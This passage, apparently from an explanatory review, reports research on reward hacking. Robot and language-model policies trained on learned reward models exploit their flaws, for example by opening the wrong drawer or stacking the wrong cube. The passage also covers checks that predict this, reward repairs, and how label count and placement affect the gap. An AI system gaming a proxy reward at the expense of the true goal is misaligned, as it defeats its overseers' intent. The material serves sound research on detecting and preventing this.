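Some of the gain in success came from episodes with undesired behaviour. Luo and colleagues added three more runs per reward, and across all eight runs, training with Robometer raised success by 10.0 points. About half of this increase came from episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one. In the control runs, such episodes made up about a quarter of the increase.

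These eight runs also meet both conditions of the two-part test for exploitation. Policies trained on Robometer had a success rate 4.5 points lower than the control policies, but their average Robometer score was 0.056 higher. Both differences exceed their margins of error.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second cabinet layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points after training on Robometer and fell by 1.6 points after training on true completion. Robometer gave the two groups almost the same average score, so this case does not clearly meet the second condition. The researchers also paired episodes from before and after Robometer training that had identical starts. Training had mostly replaced failures in which the robot accomplished little. Of 2,560 pairs, 302 changed from another kind of failure to a success,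 189 from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure, and only 45 from a success to a wrong-object failure.

In the first layout, the larger RoboReward model had the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. The method that Liang and colleagues had used on their own robot also had this effect, raising success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. That method rewards estimated progress and ends the episode once Robometer's probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the successes.

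### How a high accuracy hid the problem

Engineers often test a reward model by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a model that guesses has 0.5. On episodes from the first starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared the successes with wrong-object failures alone.

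The 512 episodes contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress and Robometer gave a low score, so the AUROC of successes against these was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average described earlier:

(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850.

Wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored all of them above every success, the AUROC would still have been 0.76.

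Something similar happened in the second layout. Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 across all episodes from before and during training, but it usually scored wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 between the two. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring episodes were wrong-object failures.

To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored episodes from the first layout with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average scores fell to about 0.01. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top drawer, which were wrong-object failures under the original instruction, averaged 0.60. The score depended on whether the robot had opened a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named.

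The larger RoboReward model also scored the middle drawer higher under this instruction, even though its training had included videos with altered instructions, so such videos are not enough on their own. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos of the same action on another object in the same scene, which would prevent a model from relying on the action alone.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues predicted when training would increase wrong-object failures by using a rule that follows from the KL-penalty formula. Under this rule, an outcome becomes more common at first if its mean score is higher than that of the episodes it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode. Before training, the mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all episodes, so both outcomes should become more common at first.

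To apply the check, an engineer runs the starting policy once, labels the outcomes, scores the episodes and compares the mean scores. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 episodes, about a tenth or less of the number used in one training run. Without a simulator, a person could label the videos. On videos of the physical arm before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have raised a warning there too.

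In a second, harder test of the idea, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so training could reinforce stacking the wrong cube instead of the right one. Robometer also scored a stack higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, called the second position in the table.

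With the near-red cube in that position, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.67 and right stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and after training on Robometer they rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. Training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, Robometer scored right stacks higher, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Testing only the swapped arrangement would not have revealed the problem.

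In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the other cube was blue in some episodes and near-red in the rest. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube low scores, 0.12 or 0.17 depending on the position. Because the policy chose the same position whatever the other cube's colour, Luo and colleagues predicted that it would learn to choose the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell to zero, as predicted. Applying the rule to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red cube, so the check depends on knowing which outcomes the policy can exchange for each other.

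Robometer also gave the blue cube low scores, which shows that it can distinguish objects that look clearly different. This may explain why it worked better than RoboReward in the experiment by Liang and colleagues but failed with two similar drawers.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and its prediction was right each time. They made seven of the predictions before training. Two of the nine concerned a repaired reward, and the table shows the other seven. The last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under a true reward, in percentage points:

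| Task | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first layout | Robometer | Increase (made after training) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, first layout | RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | Increase | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, first layout | Robometer with progress rewards | Increase | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | Increase (made after training) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
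| Stacking, target first, near-red cube | Robometer | Increase | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second, near-red cube | Robometer | No increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both colours | Robometer | No increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |

Nine correct predictions are good evidence for the rule, but they are not all independent, because several share a starting policy. They cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The work is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat it. The check works only for failures that an engineer has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

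Luo and colleagues tested the formula's numerical predictions in a further 20 training runs. The diffusion network stayed fixed, and training changed only how often the policy used each of 24 noise sequences to generate its movements. Some runs used an older reward model, LIV, which measures how well an image matches a sentence. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs. The predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89. The predictions used the increase in reward that each run had actually achieved, so they test which outcomes training favours but are not complete forecasts.

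In one drawer run on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes under stronger optimisation, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Training concentrated on the noise sequences with the highest scores, which mostly produced wrong-object failures. In this run, an engineer would have noticed the problem from the success rate alone.

### Removing the reward for moving other objects

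Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images that Robometer received. After each simulated episode, they restored the scene at each of the eight frames, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position. They didn't change Robometer, and the method needed no outcome labels.

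On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures. In training, they rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone from 20% to 69%, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

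The benefit came from moving the objects back. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved more than a millimetre. This failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

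The repair requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides any damage the robot does to other objects. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the drawer, the new images would show the glass upright, and the reward would not fall. In the drawer experiment, policies trained this way opened the upper drawer about as often as those trained on true completion, but the true-completion reward doesn't penalise side effects either.

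In another repair, Luo and colleagues fitted a success classifier for the drawer task to 384 episodes with outcome labels from the simulator, including some from policies that had trained on learned rewards. The classifier scored wrong-object failures below the average. In the second layout, training on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score made no measurable difference, so the improvement came from the classifier and its labels.

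## How the number and placement of labels change the gap

Extra labels steadily reduce some errors in a learned reward predictor but don't affect others. Whether they narrow the gap between a policy's predicted and true performance therefore depends on which error the policy is exploiting.

### Three effects of scarce labels

Suppose a robot has five equally good ways of placing a cup on a shelf, and an engineer fits a predictor to labels, which are a judge's scores out of 10 for episodes of the task. The judge is inconsistent, so labels for the same behaviour vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. In the simplest model, the predictor gives each way the average of its labels, and the average of n independent labels has an error with a standard deviation of 2/√n. If the engineer divides 25 labels equally among the five ways, the typical error is 0.89 points. With 100 labels it is 0.45,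 so quadrupling the labels halves the error. The way with the highest prediction is likely to be one whose labels happened to be too high, so its prediction is too high by 1.04 points on average with 25 labels, and by 0.52 with 100.

The robot can also push a cup off the back of the shelf. Suppose this happens in 1% of the recorded episodes, and the engineer labels randomly chosen episodes. With 25 labels, the chance that none covers such an episode is 0.99²⁵, or 78%, and with 100 labels it falls to 37%. Until one is labeled, the predictor's score for a pushed cup is extrapolated from labels on other outcomes.

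In the recordings, the arm also tends to end up raised after a success and lowered after a failure, so a predictor could score the arm's position instead of the cup's. If 2% of episodes break this pattern, the chance that no labeled episode breaks it is 60% with 25 labels and 13% with 100.

| Effect | 25 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random error for each way of placing a cup | 0.89 points | 0.45 points |
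| Chance that no label shows a pushed cup (1% of recordings) | 78% | 37% |
| Chance that no label contradicts the arm pattern (2% of recordings) | 60% | 13% |
| Either chance, if the recordings contain no such episode | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows why the placement of labels matters. If no recording shows a cup going off the back, labelling every recording would give the predictor no data on that outcome, while labelling a single episode staged to show it could be enough for the predictor to score it correctly. Even when 1% of the recordings show it, the engineer needs to label 299 at random for a 95% chance of including one.

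### Three sizes of labelled set

Tien and colleagues repeated their robot experiments with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The results for the largest set appeared earlier. All figures are averages over three runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success rate | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | −153.0 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 44% | −45.4 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | −27.4 |
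| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | −56.6 |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | −68.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | −47.2 |
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | −13.3 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | −11.9 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | −42.7 |

More labels clearly helped the feeding robot, although its success rate stayed far below the 99% that a policy trained on the true reward achieved. They made almost no difference to the scratching robot. In Reacher, the largest set of labels produced the lowest true return, even though the success rate rose. This can happen because the true return also counts distance and torque at every step, so an arm can reach the target slightly more often but behave much worse the rest of the time.

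In all nine rows, the predictor scored the policy trained on it above the competent one, so all nine pass the two-part test for exploitation. All three versions of a fourth task, Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft), also pass. Their policies had true returns of −5,496, −6,272 and −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

The comparison counts make the sets look more different than they are. Tien and colleagues compared every possible pair from 40, 120 or 324 episodes, so the largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about 8 times as many episodes. A judge who never made mistakes could put 324 episodes in order with about 2,300 well-chosen comparisons, and that order would determine the answers to all 52,326. The remaining comparisons show no new behaviour. If only one episode showed the spoon behind the patient's head, the set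 would contain one example of that behaviour, repeated in 323 pairs.

The researchers don't explain the decline in Reacher. With only three runs, one very bad policy could account for much of it. Another possible reason is that a weak correlation, such as the one between spinning speed and reward, is harder to distinguish from chance in 40 episodes than in 324. More data of the same kind would then help the predictor learn the misleading feature.

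The pattern was different in HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, the predictor scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and the competent policy at 1,101, although their true returns were 1,627 and 3,447. With 7,140 comparisons, it scored them almost equally, at 684 and 676, and the trained policy's true return rose to 2,968. With 52,326, it correctly scored the competent policy higher, but the trained policy's true return fell to 1,237 because, as noted earlier, the reinforcement learning had failed. Judged only by the trained policies' returns, the largest labelled set would look like the worst, even though it produced the best predictor. Tien and colleagues attribute that predictor's success to the simplicity of the true reward.

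### Larger predictors and more noisy labels

A larger reward predictor can represent more rules that fit the same labels, so it may need more labels to rule out the wrong ones. When Tien and colleagues enlarged the predictor but used only 780 comparisons, the policies trained on it got worse. The predictor's accuracy on held-out pairs generally fell too, so an engineer could have noticed the problem before training a policy.

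With 52,326 comparisons, only the feeding robot improved steadily as the predictor grew. In Reacher, a moderate increase in size improved performance, but a further increase made it worse than with the smallest network.

More labels could also do harm when some were wrong. When the judge chose at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, policies appeared to get worse as the label set grew from medium to large. The share of wrong labels hardly changed, at 2.7% and 2.9%, but their number rose from about 195 to about 1,500. Purely random errors, like those in the cup example, should have averaged out in the larger set. But Bradley-Terry mistakes occur mostly in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a small bonus for an irrelevant feature can decide the predicted winner. Extra labels on such pairs might therefore have strengthened a false rule, although the experiment did not test this.

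### Fitted curves for language models

The best-known measurements of how labels affect exploitation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used GPT-3 series language models and replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They then trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences.

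They optimised the predicted reward in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the predictor picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks with a gain of 0.8 at d = 2, or about 150 responses to choose from. The gain falls to 0.6 at d = 3, or about 22,000 responses, and to zero at d = 4. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs.

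Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the predicted reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d while the true reward fell.

With 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the predictor grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and the peak gain is β exp(α/β − 1), so small changes in β can change the peak a great deal. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

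More comparisons led to higher true rewards and less exploitation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating the number of comparisons to the coefficients. Below about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size were barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the true reward, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. The cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684 after the repeated training and 0.655 after training on the 8,000, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

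The researchers attribute the initial shortfall in the curves to noise, and the later fall mainly to responses unlike those in the labelled set. They reason that if the errors were Gaussian noise independent of a Gaussian true reward, the true reward would rise by a fixed fraction of the increase in predicted reward and never fall. A correlated feature could contribute to either part. For example, longer answers may get higher scores because informative answers tend to be long, or because length itself improved the labelled answers but stops helping beyond a certain point. An engineer can't determine from the curves alone which labels to collect.

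They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between predicted and true reward was almost the same. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found with handwritten rewards, where larger policies often exploited the flaws more. With only two policy sizes, the language-model result can't show a general trend.

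### Later estimates of what extra labels achieve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the number of comparisons. They find that the highest true reward that an optimised policy can reach grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL distance.

The theory assumes each response has an independent true reward, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M, which on average beats the mean reward by at most σ√(2 log 2M). A policy that moves a KL distance K from its starting point can also gain at most σ√(2K), so the smaller of the two limits applies.

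This implies strongly diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the first limit by only 37%. Under the same formula, collecting four times as many comparisons lets an engineer optimise harder, because the useful KL distance grows by log 4, or about 1.4. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about four times as many responses.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and fitted predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each predictor, they tried selecting from up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward. For the smallest predictor, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. The first two results are too close to tell which logarithmic formula is better, but the difference between them was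 statistically significant for the larger predictors with error-free labels.

The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards makes a general threshold at 2,000 unlikely, though there may have been one specific to the older models. It also confirms that more comparisons allow more optimisation before the true reward falls. However, the researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, going from two prompts in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more labels from that of wider coverage. The researchers also found each peak by measuring the true reward, which an engineer normally can't do. A higher peak doesn't indicate how badly a policy would do if training continued beyond it.

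Noise did much less harm here than in the robot experiments. When the judge chose using Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones, yet the peak still rose with the number of comparisons. Best-of-n sampling selects only from responses that the original model wrote, so it probably stays close to behaviour that the labels cover. The robots' policies could move far from their labelled episodes, and at that distance a slightly wrong rule can produce a very large error. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy, so their experiment can't show whether their language models would do the same.

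Researchers have also tested Gao and colleagues' expectations about repeated labelling. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new predictor for each, the true reward rises by βd log k under their formula. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues saw smaller gains after three rounds, which fits this pattern. But the formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that each round continues from the previous policy, which was often not the case in their experiments.

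### Which behaviour the judge sees

When an agent explores poorly, the judge learns little from comparing its clips, however many there are. Ibarz and colleagues reduced their schedule of 6,800 labels by factors of two, four and six. Without recordings of an expert player, their agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. In Q\*bert, agents with the recordings and only 1,100 labels did better than agents with all 6,800 labels but no recordings. This comparison does not isolate the effect of label placement, because the agents also learned directly from the recordings.

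In Private Eye, agents trained on preferences did much worse than agents that only imitated the expert, except when the training included automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better. This produced two more labels for every one requested at the start, without further annotation, and it placed labels on good play that the agent could not yet produce. An automatic label could be wrong if the expert's clip happened to show nothing useful.

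Choosing well among the agent's own clips is harder. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several predictors disagreed, but Ibarz and colleagues found this no better than choosing at random. On physical robots, as described earlier, asking for labels on the highest-scoring states worked well.

Even labels on the exploiting policy's own behaviour may not be enough to stop the exploitation. In the experiment by Tien and colleagues mentioned earlier, each of 50 rounds added ten episodes from the latest policy, and the program compared them with one another and with the original episodes. The predictor still made few errors on test pairs, but the policy remained poor. This may be because each round continued training the same policy, which was the least reliable choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. In the HalfCheetah retraining test, predictors trained on the same number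 of labels differed greatly in how well they trained a new policy.

### Using predicted preferences as labels

Engineers can also enlarge a labelled set without collecting more human labels, by treating the predictor's confident predictions as labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) does this with pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience. It labels a clip as preferred if the predictor gives that clip more than a 99% chance of being preferred, or more than 99.9% for some tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the clip's predicted return must exceed the other clip's by about 4.6 to pass the 99% threshold and 6.9 to pass the 99.9% threshold.

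Training a predictor on its own labels can turn a guess into a rule that the training data appear to support. In the earlier example where the large box was red in every labelled pair, suppose the predictor has learned to add 1 for a large box and 6 for a red one, a split that the human labels neither support nor contradict. In an unlabelled pair with a large blue box and a small red one, the red box scores 5 higher, so the predicted probability that it is better is 99.3%. Training then adds a label that marks the small red box as better. The size rule and the colour rule previously had the same loss, but now the colour rule's loss is lower.

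A confidence filter doesn't remove such errors, because a predictor can be confident and wrong. In the earlier example, the spinning arm gains an extra 2 per step, or 100 over a 50-step clip, so the predictor would confidently prefer it to an arm that reaches the target. As the policy spins the arm more, the agent stores more clips of spinning, so the number of wrong labels can grow.

A strict threshold makes these errors easier to correct. When the predictor gives the wrong clip a probability P of winning, a correct human label pushes the predicted difference toward the correct answer with strength P, while a predicted label pushes it the other way with strength 1 − P. One human label therefore balances 99 predicted labels of equal weight at P = 0.99, but only 19 at P = 0.95. Once human labels bring P below the threshold, training stops using the wrong predicted label. This works only if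 a person labels a pair that exposes the error.

Park and colleagues also recompute the predicted labels at every training step, so a mistake does not stay in the data permanently. Every batch contains human labels, normally one for every four unlabelled pairs, so they keep their share of the batch even when there are many more unlabelled clips. Park and colleagues keep requesting human labels as the policy changes, but they choose which pairs to query by how much three predictors disagree. If all three confidently rate the spinning arm as better, the method is unlikely to request a human label for it and may keep labelling it as better.

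They also create extra training examples by cutting 60-step clips to a random length of 45 to 55 steps, assuming that the judge's preference stays the same. This adds variety, but a cut could remove the event that decided the preference, such as the moment a window opens.

In simulation, SURF needed 400 queries to train a robot to open a window as reliably as one trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE, the method it extends, had needed 2,500. For a walking robot, the improvement was greatest with only 50 or 100 queries. Performance fell with a confidence threshold of 95%. It also fell slightly with seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data. The original labels came from a program that never made mistakes, and the experiments measured how well the policies performed, not how often the confident labels were wrong.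 The results show that reusing predictions can help considerably, but not that it is safe when human labels contain a misleading correlation.

### How far fewer labels mean more exploitation

Adding labels usually reduces exploitation when they cover new behaviour and the policy stays close to the reward predictor's training data. These conditions held in the language-model experiments, and the feeding robot followed the same pattern. More labels don't reliably help when they repeat the same correlations, contain mistakes, or come from a predictor with the same error. The scratching robot may be another exception, since it improved sharply only when the researchers gave its predictor a more useful input.

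Test accuracy does not show whether more labels from the same source would help. In the four tasks where Tien and colleagues found exploitation at every dataset size, accuracy rose with each increase in the number of labels, but the true return rose each time only in Feeding. A more informative test would be to fit predictors to a quarter, half and all of the labels, train a policy on one of these predictors, and compare the accuracy of all three on newly judged episodes from that policy. If accuracy on those episodes rises with the number of labels, more labels from the same source should help. If it stays flat while ordinary test accuracy rises, the engineer probably needs labels on different behaviour, or a predictor with different inputs.
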